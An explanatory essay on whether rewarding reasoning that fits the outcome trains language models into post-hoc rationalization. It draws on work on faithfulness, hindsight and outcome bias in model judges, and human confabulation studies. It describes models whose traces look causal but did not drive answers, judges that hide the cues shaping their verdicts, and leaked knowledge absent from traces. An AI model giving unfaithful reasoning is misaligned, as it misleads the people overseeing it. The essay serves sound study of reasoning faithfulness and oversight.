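# Does rewarding explanations that fit the outcome train post-hoc rationalization?

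## The question, the argument and how models are rewarded

Post-hoc rationalization means presenting reasons as the basis for a conclusion that one reached without them. Psychologists have long studied it in people, and it is now also a question about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many of these models write out their reasoning before they answer, and their training rewards reasoning that ended in the right answer, or in a forecast close to what later happened. This might teach a model to reason better, but it might also teach the model to write explanations that only look as if they would have predicted the result.

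Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, once listed the question "Will Sebastian Korda reach the quarterfinals of the Australian Open?" Korda, an American tennis player, did not reach them. Before the tournament, a model might have reasoned about this question in two ways. It might have started from a base rate, reasoning that a quarterfinalist has to win four matches, that players ranked near Korda do so about one time in twelve, and that the week's news gave no reason to depart from that figure. It would then have forecast an 8% chance. Or it might have reasoned that the newspaper headlines about Korda sounded flat and that flat headlines tend to come before early exits, and forecast a 4% chance.

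*LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger, 2025) uses the Korda question as one of its test cases and trains models on thousands of similar questions. In each pair of forecasts, the one with the smaller distance |p − o| ranks higher, where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The headline-reader's forecast, at a distance of 0.04, ranks above the base rate, at 0.08, so training on the pair makes the model more likely to produce text like the headline-reader's.

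A model might learn from this to give long shots lower numbers, or to look for moods in headlines. One comparison can't settle which. If Korda's true chance was 8%, the base-rate forecast was exactly right, but it would still lose the comparison 92 times in 100. Turtel and colleagues had pairs for 9,427 questions, which carry far more information, and their models did forecast later events better. However, better forecasts don't show what happened to the reasoning written before them.

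### Reasoning traces and how training changes them

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from probabilities it computes from all the text so far. The text it writes before its answer is its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes this process as drawing a trace r from p(r | x), where x is the question, and then an answer y from p(y | x, r). The trace can therefore influence the answer, but the formula doesn't require it to. The model may already strongly favour one answer after reading the question, in which case almost any trace would be followed by that answer.

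In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, each response receives a numerical score called the reward, and an update changes the model's internal weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a well-known method. The model wrote 16 responses to each question, with the reasoning in one marked part and the answer in another, and a simple program checked the final answer. The developers then subtracted the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are right, and right counts as 1 and wrong as 0, each right response gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. That figure applies to the whole response, so an irrelevant remark in a correct solution is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. DeepSeek also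 rewarded the layout but did not constrain what the reasoning contained. Accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition for school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked better. Before DPO, developers usually fitted a separate reward model to people's comparisons and then ran reinforcement learning against it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to skip both steps by adjusting the language model directly. DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, measured against a frozen copy of the original model, and makes the largest adjustments for pairs the model currently orders most wrongly. The calculation is the same whether the "better" mark comes from a person's taste or, as with Korda, from a tennis result. Both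 DPO and the earlier method make a stretch of text, including the trace, more or less probable, and neither has a term for how the model arrived at that text.

### Outcome rewards and process rewards

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer or forecast. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) formally defines it as zero at every token except the last, where the complete response gets its score. For a mathematics problem, the score may be 1 or 0. For a forecast, it is often based on the Brier score, (p − o)², where lower is better. The two Korda forecasts have Brier scores of 0.0016 and 0.0064. A process reward depends on the steps of the reasoning, and is more expensive to collect because someone or something has to judge those steps. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also warns that models exploit a badly specified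 process reward more easily.

A model can reach the right answer through faulty working. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on grade-school problems. One model learned from its own solutions, keeping only those that ended in the right answer. Another learned to imitate solutions written by people, which the researchers count as supervision of the process. The two models gave wrong final answers about as often, 23.5% of the time for the first and 22.3% for the second. The researchers then asked people to look for mistakes in the working on problems that each model had answered correctly. They found at least one false step in 19.8% of the first model's traces and 11.4% of the second's. The raters often disagreed about what counts as a mistake, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

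Forecasting adds luck to the problem. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) examined 150 research runs by leading models on 30 open Polymarket questions. They found errors in some runs, such as overstated evidence or an unsupported jump in probability, but the models predicted the event correctly about as often in those runs as in the others. Thirty questions is a small sample, and careful research might well prove more accurate over three thousand. Chai and colleagues responded with a process reward that doesn't use the outcome. A second language model scores each stretch of research on its searches, evidence, inferences, probabilities and record-keeping, using only the information available at that point. A stretch with invented facts gets −1, whatever its other merits.

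### Faithfulness and plausibility

A trace can contain poor reasoning and still accurately report how the model reached its answer. The headline-reader's trace about Korda may do this if its poor reasoning is how the model got to 4%. The base-rate trace may be a flawless argument that played no part in producing the 8%. Rationalization concerns the accuracy of the report, not the quality of the reasoning. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines two terms that researchers on explanation use for this. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process.

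Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, imagine a model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy from medical records. The model explains its prediction by citing the patient's white blood cell count and serotonin level, which a doctor finds reassuring. But the prediction is actually based on the time since the patient's last visit and the weekday of the appointment, so the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. If the model had written "because the appointment is on a Tuesday", its explanation would have been faithful, but the doctor would have thought it absurd.

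Researchers can easily measure an explanation's plausibility by asking readers. They have to test faithfulness indirectly, because nobody can read a model's actual reasoning from its weights and compare the explanation with it. Sun warns that these indirect tests rest on different assumptions and may measure different things.

### Four arrangements

"Rewarding explanations that fit the outcome" covers several practices. They differ in whether the writer had the answer, and in what earns the reward.

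- (a) The model writes its trace without knowing the outcome, and only the answer or forecast counts.
- (b) The model writes its trace without knowing the outcome, and an outcome-aware judge, a person or model who knows how things turned out, rates the reasoning.
- (c) The writer gets the answer first and composes an explanation that leads to it. This answer-shown explanation then serves as training data.
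- (d) A judge rates how the explanation looks together with the answer.

DeepSeek's mathematics training and the ranking of forecasts by Turtel and colleagues both belong to (a). So does *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026), which let a model search the web and rewarded its Brier score on more than 2,100 Polymarket questions. *Future-as-Label* (2026) generalizes the idea by treating any real event, once it resolves, as a delayed training label. In most of this forecasting work, the event is already over when training begins but the model does not know the outcome, so the training stays in (a) only if nothing about the outcome leaks. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) made forecasting questions from newspaper articles and found that the wording of many questions gave the answer away. When those hints were left in,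 training made the model a worse forecaster. A trace written by a model that can see such a hint moves from (a) towards (c).

Arrangement (b) is common in mathematics. For example, the people who marked steps for Uesato and colleagues could see the reference solution. *WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) uses the same arrangement to evaluate forecasting models, though not to train them. After an event resolves, a program that knows the outcome builds a graph of the developments that led to it. The model's forecast graph earns credit for each of the five most important of these developments that it includes. The rubric of Chai and colleagues also grades reasoning, but the judge doesn't see the outcome.

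In (c), the answer y is fixed before the explanation is drawn, so the explanation comes from p(z | x, y), whereas a trace in (a) comes from p(r | x). Sun calls the corresponding design "predict-then-explain". Jacovi and Goldberg discuss a closely related design, in which a separate component learns from written explanations to produce text about a decision already made, and they note that nothing guarantees the text is faithful. A model trained on explanations written with the answer shown will usually still write its own explanations before its answers, so a reader who sees only the output cannot tell it from a model trained under (a).

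Ordinary chatbot training often amounts to (d). Agarwal and colleagues argue that training optimizes for plausibility when people reward the responses they find coherent. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) does this more deliberately. It trains models that act as judges and multiplies a score for the judge's rationale by a score for its verdict, so a low score on either lowers the product.

### The argument

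The case for worry has three premises.

1. Many explanations fit a known outcome, and few of them would have predicted it.
2. Rewarding fit makes fitting explanations more frequent, whatever produced them.
3. The reward does not depend on whether the explanation produced the answer.

Therefore, the argument concludes, such training yields post-hoc rationalization.

Premise 1 applies to explanations written by people as well as by machines. A hard draw, poor form, nerves or the Melbourne heat would each have fitted Korda's exit. Before the tournament, a careful forecaster could have used hardly any of these to decide how far to move from the base rate. Similarly, many workings in mathematics reach the right number through a false step. The premise would be false if explanations written to fit a known outcome predicted new cases as well as explanations written without knowledge of it.

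Premise 2 is about the training update, which reinforces an explanation that fit the outcome by luck as strongly as one that fit because its method was good. Lucky fits are common when there are few possible answers. Chandak and colleagues make this complaint about yes-or-no questions, where incorrect reasoning often earns the reward because it has an even chance of being right by luck. For that reason, they preferred questions with open answers, such as the name of a new prime minister. Evidence would refute the premise if it showed that, over many questions, training makes explanations whose method keeps working more common and removes those that fit by luck.

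Premise 3 is about what the score leaves out. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, offer a way to measure it. They cut a trace off at successive points, make the model answer immediately, and record how much the probability of its final answer changes. If the probability hardly changes, the trace made little difference. Separately, they ask another model whether the trace alone, without the question, points to one answer. A trace can point clearly to an answer while having made little difference to it, which roughly describes a well-written rationalization. An outcome reward includes neither measurement. Premise 3 would be false if traces that made no difference to their answers earned reliably less reward than traces that did, for instance because the model could not reach the right answer without working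 through the steps.

The argument also relies on an unstated premise. A reward that does not depend on where an explanation came from does not, by itself, favor rationalization over reasoning. For rationalization to spread, it must be at least as easy for the model to produce and score about as well. How easy it is differs greatly between the arrangements. In (c), the writer has the answer from the start and needs only an explanation that leads to it, while in (a), the model has to find the answer before there is anything to reward.

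## Why an explanation looks better once the outcome is known

Premise 1 holds that many explanations fit a known outcome but few of them would have predicted it. This would matter little if raters could identify those few. The outcome-aware judge in arrangement (b) reads a reasoning trace after the outcome is known, and could in principle discount reasoning that is convincing only in hindsight. Psychologists have studied people in this position for fifty years, and researchers have more recently tested language models in it.

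### Narrative fallacy, hindsight bias and outcome bias

Nassim Taleb made the narrative fallacy famous in *The Black Swan* (2007). The book's glossary defines it as our "need to fit a story or pattern" to facts, whether or not they are connected. In another entry, he notes that it is easier to predict how an ice cube will melt into a puddle than to work out the cube's shape from the puddle. This is a reason to distrust such stories, because many causes would produce the same tennis result, just as cubes of many shapes would leave the same puddle.

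People who know an outcome overestimate how foreseeable it was, an error called hindsight bias. They also judge decisions by how they turned out, which is called outcome bias. *Teaching common cognitive biases and associated errors in veterinary neurologic diagnosis* illustrates outcome bias with animals that regain the use of their limbs after treatment. The vet credits the treatment, although some of these animals would have recovered without it, and brings the same mistaken belief to the next patient.

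A person can make any one of these errors without the others. Suppose Anna decides that Korda lost because of the Melbourne heat, but admits that she had given him the usual 8% chance of getting through and would do so again. She has at most committed the narrative fallacy. Ben wrote down 8% before the tournament and now remembers writing 3%. That is hindsight bias, even if he has no explanation for the loss. Carla agrees that the chance was 8%, but calls a friend a fool for paying five cents for a ticket worth a dollar if Korda got through. The ticket was worth eight cents, so the friend made a good bet that happened to lose, and Carla shows only outcome bias.

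### Why a richer story can seem likelier

Taleb asks his readers to compare two statements about a man called Joey. In one, Joey seemed happily married and killed his wife. In the other, he seemed happily married and killed his wife to get her inheritance. The version with the motive seems likelier at first, but it can't be. If A is the killing and B is the motive, then

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A),

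and since P(B | A) is at most 1, the product is never above P(A). Suppose that one such man in 100,000 kills his wife, and that one in ten of those does it for the money. The bare statement then has a chance of 1 in 100,000 and the richer one a chance of 1 in a million. The bare statement also covers every man who killed out of jealousy or madness.

The mistake is tempting because a man who wants his wife's money badly enough is more likely to kill her than a man about whom nothing is known, so P(A | B) is well above P(A). A reader may confuse how well the motive explains the killing with how likely the whole statement is. In the standard demonstration, published in 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a politically active young woman named Linda to students. About 85% of them ranked "bank teller and feminist" as more probable than "bank teller".

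An explanation can still be improbable after the outcome is known. Once the killing is certain, the inheritance story still has only a one-in-ten chance of being true. Each speculative link added to a story lowers the chance that the whole story is true. If an explanation of Korda's exit has four such links, each 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 41%. But adding evidence to a trace, such as a player's ranking or past results, can make a forecast better.

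Recent language models break the rule that a combination can't be more likely than either of its parts less often than people do. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, cites a comparison in which 18.8% of GPT-5's judgments broke it, compared with 58.5% of people's. Jhang's own test described people such as Tomasz, who spends his weekends watching birds, and asked how likely he was to both drive a long-haul truck and belong to a birdwatching club. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and one setting of Gemini 3.8 Flash rated such combinations, on average, below the less likely part alone. But four of the configurations rated the combination two to three points higher, relative to that part, when each question came in a separate conversation than when all of them came together. A judge that scores one explanation at a time works under the separate condition,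 which gave worse results. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that model judges also tend to prefer longer answers, even when these are less clear or accurate, so a padded explanation may win even if the judge makes no error about probability.

### What knowing the outcome does to people

Baruch Fischhoff ran the founding experiment on hindsight in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). His participants read a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probabilities of four possible endings. He told one group nothing about how the war ended, and told each of four other groups that a different one of the endings had happened. On average, people who weren't told an ending gave a British victory a probability of 34%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. The probability of a Gurkha victory rose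 similarly, from 21% to 38%, among those told that the Gurkhas had won. Since all the groups read the same account, the difference came from the reported ending.

Fischhoff also asked people how relevant each fact in the account was, and their answers depended on which ending they had heard. This may matter more than the probabilities for someone judging explanations, because a person who knows the ending sees the facts that point to it as the important ones, and will probably think well of an explanation that picked them out. In another experiment, Fischhoff told people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and the bias persisted. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) repeated that experiment with 890 people and found the bias again, at about 0.6 standard deviations. *Complexity in simulation-based education*, an overview for medical educators, cites a review that identified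 more than 800 articles on hindsight bias. The overview also reports that researchers have found the bias across age groups and cultures.

Some of the effect may come from how people understand the question. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, had each participant judge the same scenarios three times. Participants showed the usual bias, but their probabilities fell again when they were asked for a foresight judgment after a hindsight one. People who knew the outcome could therefore reduce its influence on their estimates when the task clearly required it. This suggests that a judge with good instructions might do better than Fischhoff's results alone would imply, though it is harder to correct an estimate by the right amount than to move it in the right direction.

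Jonathan Baron and John Hershey isolated outcome bias in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one of their cases, a physician decides to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and add about five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. Students rated the decision once after reading that the operation succeeded and once after reading that the man died, with other cases in between. On average, they rated the same decisions more highly after a success. Hindsight bias can't explain the difference, because the text states the 8% risk and the students didn't have to remember how likely death had seemed beforehand. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the study in 2023 with 692 people and found a stronger effect than the original. The effect appeared even among people who said that outcomes should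 not count in such ratings.

### Can anyone test a story about the past?

Historians have an interest in resisting Taleb, who calls history a "narrative discipline" and doubts most of what they write about causes. In *The Black Swan and the owl of Minerva*, Bennett (2014) replies on their behalf that Taleb applies psychological findings about memory to a different kind of work. Historians reconstruct the past from sources rather than remembering it, and a source can reveal things its author never meant to tell. If a letter mentions that the authorities have banned some activity, a historian can infer that people knew of the activity and that someone objected to it, even if the letter is wrong about the ban.

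Evidence can count against an explanation built in this way. If an injury put Korda out, the match records should show slower serves or a visit from the physiotherapist, and if they show neither, the injury explanation is doubtful. So a causal story about the past need not be an arbitrary pattern imposed on the facts, and Taleb's argument is too sweeping if it implies that all such stories are equally worthless.

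But this defense answers only part of premise 1. An explanation can pass every test against the sources and still have been useless for predicting the outcome, because nobody could have known about the injury beforehand or because many injured players win. Bennett himself observes that few branches of scholarship are as skeptical about prediction as history. He also grants Taleb's point about "silent evidence," that winners leave more records than losers, so a trait that looks like the cause of success may have been just as common among people who failed. The defense also works only when the judge checks the records, and most judges of reasoning traces just read the text and give it a number. In an older debate about accommodation, philosophers of science disagree about whether fitting already known facts can count as evidence at all.

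### Language models as judges

The early evidence on models is limited. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2024) ran eight experiments on moral and legal judgment with four models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, and found that the models tended to exaggerate effects found in people. One experiment tested hindsight in judgments of responsibility. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) included hindsight among the thirty biases it tested. The model had to predict what independent evaluators who didn't know the true value of some quantity would estimate, both with and without that value in its prompt. A shift towards the true value counted as bias.

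*Hindsight bias in clinical temporal reasoning* (Matsuura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied models that saw later data while judging clinical timelines. Jhang describes the result as shifts consistent with hindsight. That wording is suitably careful, because later data can also be legitimate information. A patient's blood test on Thursday bears on what was wrong on Monday, so a model that revises its judgment after seeing the test may be reasoning well. The revision is a mistake only if the question was what a doctor should have thought on Monday.

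In November 2026 Jhang separated these possibilities. The study took 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible consequences, and asked for probabilities in four ways:

- before the model had any outcome;
- after it had the outcome, as a prediction from the situation alone, with an instruction to set the outcome aside;
- the same, without that instruction;
- after it had the outcome, with the original question simply repeated.

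In the last version the right answer is 100%, because the event has happened and nothing tells the model to pretend otherwise. A high figure there is therefore not a bias. In the second version the right answer is whatever the model said in foresight. Four configurations (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at high and low reasoning settings) gave the reported outcome a lower probability than they had in foresight, the opposite of the human pattern. The average drop was about 4 points for Gemini at its high setting and 2 points at its low one. Without the instruction to set the outcome aside, Sonnet's figure was 3.9 points higher and Gemini's at the high setting was 0.9 points higher.

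So these models overcorrected, at least on small, familiar events. The differences are below the 5 points that Jhang had set in advance as the smallest difference worth caring about. Jhang also notes that the models may have seen the situations in training, because they come from a public collection, and that noise in the foresight answers could have contributed to the result. The experiment is a good reason to stop assuming that models inherit hindsight bias in its human form. But the models didn't grade anyone's reasoning in it, so it doesn't justify trusting them to judge reasoning when they know the outcome.

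Outcome bias may be the bigger problem when a model judge scores reasoning steps. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* describes "fallacy oversight", in which the judge overlooks faulty steps and considers only whether the final result is correct. Its process reward is then effectively an outcome reward.

Other cues have similar effects. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that could inspect a database after another program had moved it. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived and scored the job 0.99. When its instructions included an incorrect negative verdict attributed to an expert, it confirmed the same 200 rows but scored the job 0.70 and failed it. A known outcome is a stronger cue than an expert's opinion because it is true, so the judge has even less reason to discount it.

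Reading the judge's reasons is a weak safeguard. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) tested judges on answers labeled as recent or old, or as the work of an expert, a person or a model. The labels changed the verdicts, but the judges almost never mentioned the labels in their rationales.

### Telling a judge to ignore what it knows

The natural remedy is to tell the rater to judge the reasoning as if they did not know the outcome. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested a version of this on nine models and 477 forecasting questions. All the models had probably seen the answers to the older questions in training, and none could have seen the answers to the newer ones. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done equally well on both sets, but it closed only 48% of the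 gap. It closed 91% for business questions and 33% for politics and geopolitics, where the outcomes are well known.

Li and colleagues checked whether the newer questions were just harder, using questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell before the knowledge cutoff of DeepSeek-V3.2 and after that of GPT-5.1. DeepSeek-V3.2 did better, with a Brier score of 0.136 compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1, although the two did about equally well on questions that were new to both. Because it covers only two models, this comparison is modest evidence that leaked knowledge, rather than difficulty, is the explanation.

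The leak was not visible in the models' reasoning traces. An audit found that 98.8% of the traces from models trained specifically to reason did not mention anything after the cutoff, yet these models had the larger remaining gaps. A person reviewing the traces would have concluded that the instruction had worked.

In both studies, pretending not to know the outcome produced different answers from actually not knowing it. Jhang's models overcorrected for the outcome, while those of Li and colleagues corrected too little. This may be because the models got the outcome in different ways. Jhang stated it in one sentence of the prompt, which a model can identify and try to counteract. In Li and colleagues' forecasting study, it was spread through what the models had learned, mixed with everything else they knew about the election or the war.

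Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, measured that difference directly, though for facts other than outcomes. They wrote 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender. They then compared each answer with the same model's answer when the text left these details out. The table shows the average distance between the two, in log-odds of "yes" against "no", so zero would mean the model perfectly imitated not knowing the person's race and gender.

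| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted copy, placed after the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The instructions reduced some of the systematic bias toward one group over another. But they all moved the answers further from those of a model that really didn't know, and asking the model to imagine that it didn't know moved them furthest. Both models are old by late 2026 standards, and race and gender carry social expectations that a tennis result does not. Still, *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports a similar failure with judges that had seen earlier scores. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the effect in the case where the researchers tried them.

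Christian and Mazor succeeded by actually withholding the information. They gave each model a tool for sending a redacted question to a fresh copy of itself, and the models mostly accepted the copy's answer. This method depends on proper redaction, however. When Qwen was told to ignore race and gender and wrote the redacted question itself, it left gendered pronouns in 78% of its requests.

### Consequences for arrangement (b)

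Knowing the outcome harms training when it raises a judge's scores for some explanations more than others. Adding two points to every explanation would do no harm, because the order within each preference pair would stay the same and methods that subtract a group's average would remove the two points. As an example of uneven increases, a judge who doesn't know the outcome might give the base-rate trace about Korda 7 out of 10 and the headline-reader's trace 5. After Korda's defeat, the remark about flat headlines seems perceptive, while the base rate seems as dull as before. If hindsight adds three points to the headline-reader's trace and none to the base-rate trace, the headline-reader's trace scores higher, 8 to 7. Fischhoff's finding about relevance suggests that hindsight does raise scores unevenly, and that it favors explanations that dwell on whatever later mattered.

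How much this matters depends on the subject. In mathematics, the right answer follows from the problem, so a reference solution helps a marker find errors, and the main danger is leniency towards bad steps that end in the right answer. In forecasting, an excellent forecast can turn out wrong, so a judge can learn little from the outcome about the quality of one piece of reasoning, but knowing the outcome makes one set of facts look important. The method of Chi and colleagues credits a forecast for naming the developments that led to the outcome. Used as a reward, it would reward guessing the right story even when no evidence available beforehand supported that story over its rivals.

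Chai and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the outcome from the judge, but a judge can still infer the outcome from documents written afterwards. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, gave four language models different descriptions of the same emergency patients. The models named the right diagnosis in 25.4% of cases when given a reconstruction of what the hospital had recorded on arrival, 39.7% when given summaries based on notes that doctors wrote after the diagnosis was known, and 45.3% when given the histories from the discharge notes themselves. Deleting the names of diagnoses left the gap unchanged, because the choice of symptoms and wording still pointed to the answer. The gap is an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, since a doctor at the bedside would have asked questions that the arrival records don't contain. Still, it is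 safer to give the judge only documents from before the event and let the outcome affect the reward separately, through the forecast's score.

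## Confabulation: sincere reasons that did not cause the choice

Hindsight distorts how people judge explanations of events. People can also be wrong when they explain their own choices, even seconds after making them. Under premise 3, the reward does not depend on whether an explanation produced the answer. That omission can matter even for explanations written by people, because a rater can't assume that the stated reason is the one that moved the writer.

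### Four explanations of one choice

Neurologists first used the word "confabulation" for patients with damaged memories who describe events that never happened and believe what they say. Psychologists now also use it for reasons that people sincerely give for a choice but that did not cause it. The fact given as the reason may still be true. Someone who says "I took the flat because it's quiet" may well live in a quiet flat, even though the quiet did not lead them to choose it.

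Suppose Nina rents a flat on Elm Street instead of one on Oak Street and tells a friend she chose it because it is quieter. Her statement could be any of four things.

| | What led Nina to choose Elm Street | What Nina believes |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | Her former boyfriend lives next door. | She knows that he was the reason and the quiet was not. |
| Post-hoc rationalization | She fell for the place as she walked in. | She thinks quiet is a good reason to live there, and hasn't asked herself whether it was her reason. |
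| Confabulation | She saw it last, and the last flat she sees tends to appeal to her most. | She is sure that the quiet decided it. |
| Motivated reasoning | She judged it quieter, but she already wanted it for the balcony, so she visited Elm Street on a Sunday morning and Oak Street in the rush hour. | She thinks she compared the noise fairly. |

These kinds overlap. Post-hoc rationalization is defined by where the reason came from, so a rationalization is also a confabulation if the speaker fully believes it, and also a lie if she knows it is false. Motivated reasoning differs because the stated reason helped cause the choice. If builders had been drilling on Elm Street that Sunday, the Nina in the last row might have taken the other flat, while the other three Ninas would have signed anyway.

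### Split-brain patients

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibers that joins the two halves of the brain. Each half controls the opposite hand and receives what appears on the opposite side of the visual field, and in most people the left half controls speech. After the operation, an experimenter can show a picture mainly to the half that cannot speak by flashing it briefly on the left.

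Michael Gazzaniga began testing split-brain patients in the 1960s. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* retells his best-known experiment, in which a patient's left hemisphere received a picture of a chicken claw and his right hemisphere a snow scene. Asked to point to matching cards, he chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel, which matched the snow, with his left. When he was asked to explain, he said that the claw goes with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. *A little history goes a long way* (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020) describes a patient whose right hemisphere received the written command "stand up". He stood, and when asked why, he said, "Oh, I needed to stretch." Gazzaniga attributed such stories to what he called the interpreter, a process in the left hemisphere that makes sense of what the body has just done.

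These cases are persuasive because the experimenter knows the real cause, having supplied it. However, there are few such patients, and their brains were abnormal before the surgery. The two halves of the brain are also less completely separated than textbooks suggest. According to *Split-Brain*, a 2020 review by de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, patients can say aloud that something appeared on the left and where it was. When they told earlier researchers that they had seen nothing, they may have meant that they couldn't name it. One half may also inform the other through tiny movements of the eyes or face.

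This makes it less certain that the speaking half of the patient's brain had no information about the snow. It doesn't make his explanation more credible, since he presumably would have mentioned the snow if he had known about it. The bigger difficulty is that he lacked information that a person with an intact brain would have had. His answer shows what people can do when they don't have access to the real cause, but not how often this happens to anyone else.

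### Causes that people could not report

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argued that everyone confabulates. In one study, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position when giving their reasons. When the interviewer asked directly whether position had mattered, almost all said no.

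In another study, 81 students memorized pairs of words and then answered quick questions. Those who had learned "ocean–moon", for instance, were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, eight such cues doubled the frequency of the intended answers, from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they explained answering "Tide" by saying that it is the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it or that they liked the box.

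Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone holding one to reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When people got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. They typically tied a weight to a cord and made a pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third credited the hint, even under persistent questioning. One participant, a psychology professor, reported that he had pictured monkeys swinging from trees. Maier first gave some people a useless hint by twirling a weight on a cord, and all of them said that it had helped and the swinging cord had not.

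Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by asking themselves what would plausibly cause such a choice, much as a stranger would, rather than by consulting a memory of making it. To test this, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows had women read the file of an applicant for a job as a crisis counselor. They varied five details in the file, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and estimated how each detail had influenced their ratings. Other women, who saw no file, guessed how such details would influence them.

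The two groups gave very similar answers, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99. For ratings of the applicant's intelligence, the readers' reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the details' true effects, and the outsiders' guesses had a correlation of 0.98. The readers' reports were inaccurate for liking, sympathy and flexibility, with correlations of −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11. People can therefore be right about their own reasons simply because the usual theory happens to be right. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that a report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

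### Were the reports really wrong?

Nisbett and Wilson admitted several weaknesses. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The researchers had also picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so the studies can't show how often people are wrong in daily life. (They add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.)

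They also conceded that a participant may have been right to think something else mattered more. For example, a shopper might say that she chose the last pair because it felt sheerer. Perhaps its position made it feel sheerer to her. Her reason would then be a real cause of her choice, and her mistake would be to deny that position played a part.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a related objection, that researchers have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. A shopper who can't name what influenced her may still know what it was like to compare the stockings and settle on one. This is a fair defense of introspection, but it is less useful for judging whether an explanation is faithful, because faithfulness concerns what produced the answer, and the shoppers left out something that influenced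 their choice.

Other psychologists objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report. They reanalyzed the counselor study and concluded that its participants did have some access to what had influenced them. By the late 1980s, the debate had stalled. Johansson, Hall and colleagues argue in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (2006) that this happened because nobody could show that a given report wasn't genuine without knowing what a genuine one should look like. The stockings study has the same problem with individual shoppers. Some of those who picked the pair on the right would have picked it wherever it lay, and we can't tell from the data which ones.

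### Choice blindness

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to secretly hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

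Participants immediately noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%). Including swaps they mentioned in an interview afterwards, they noticed at most 26%. Even people who had unlimited time and looked at pairs of dissimilar faces immediately noticed no more than 27%. The researchers called this failure to notice "choice blindness".

Some participants then justified the choice with a feature that only the substituted face had. For example, someone who had picked a blond woman might say that they liked dark hair. This is stronger evidence than the stockings provide, because it shows that the reason a particular person gave cannot have caused their choice. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations just as detailed, emotional and certain as the rest.

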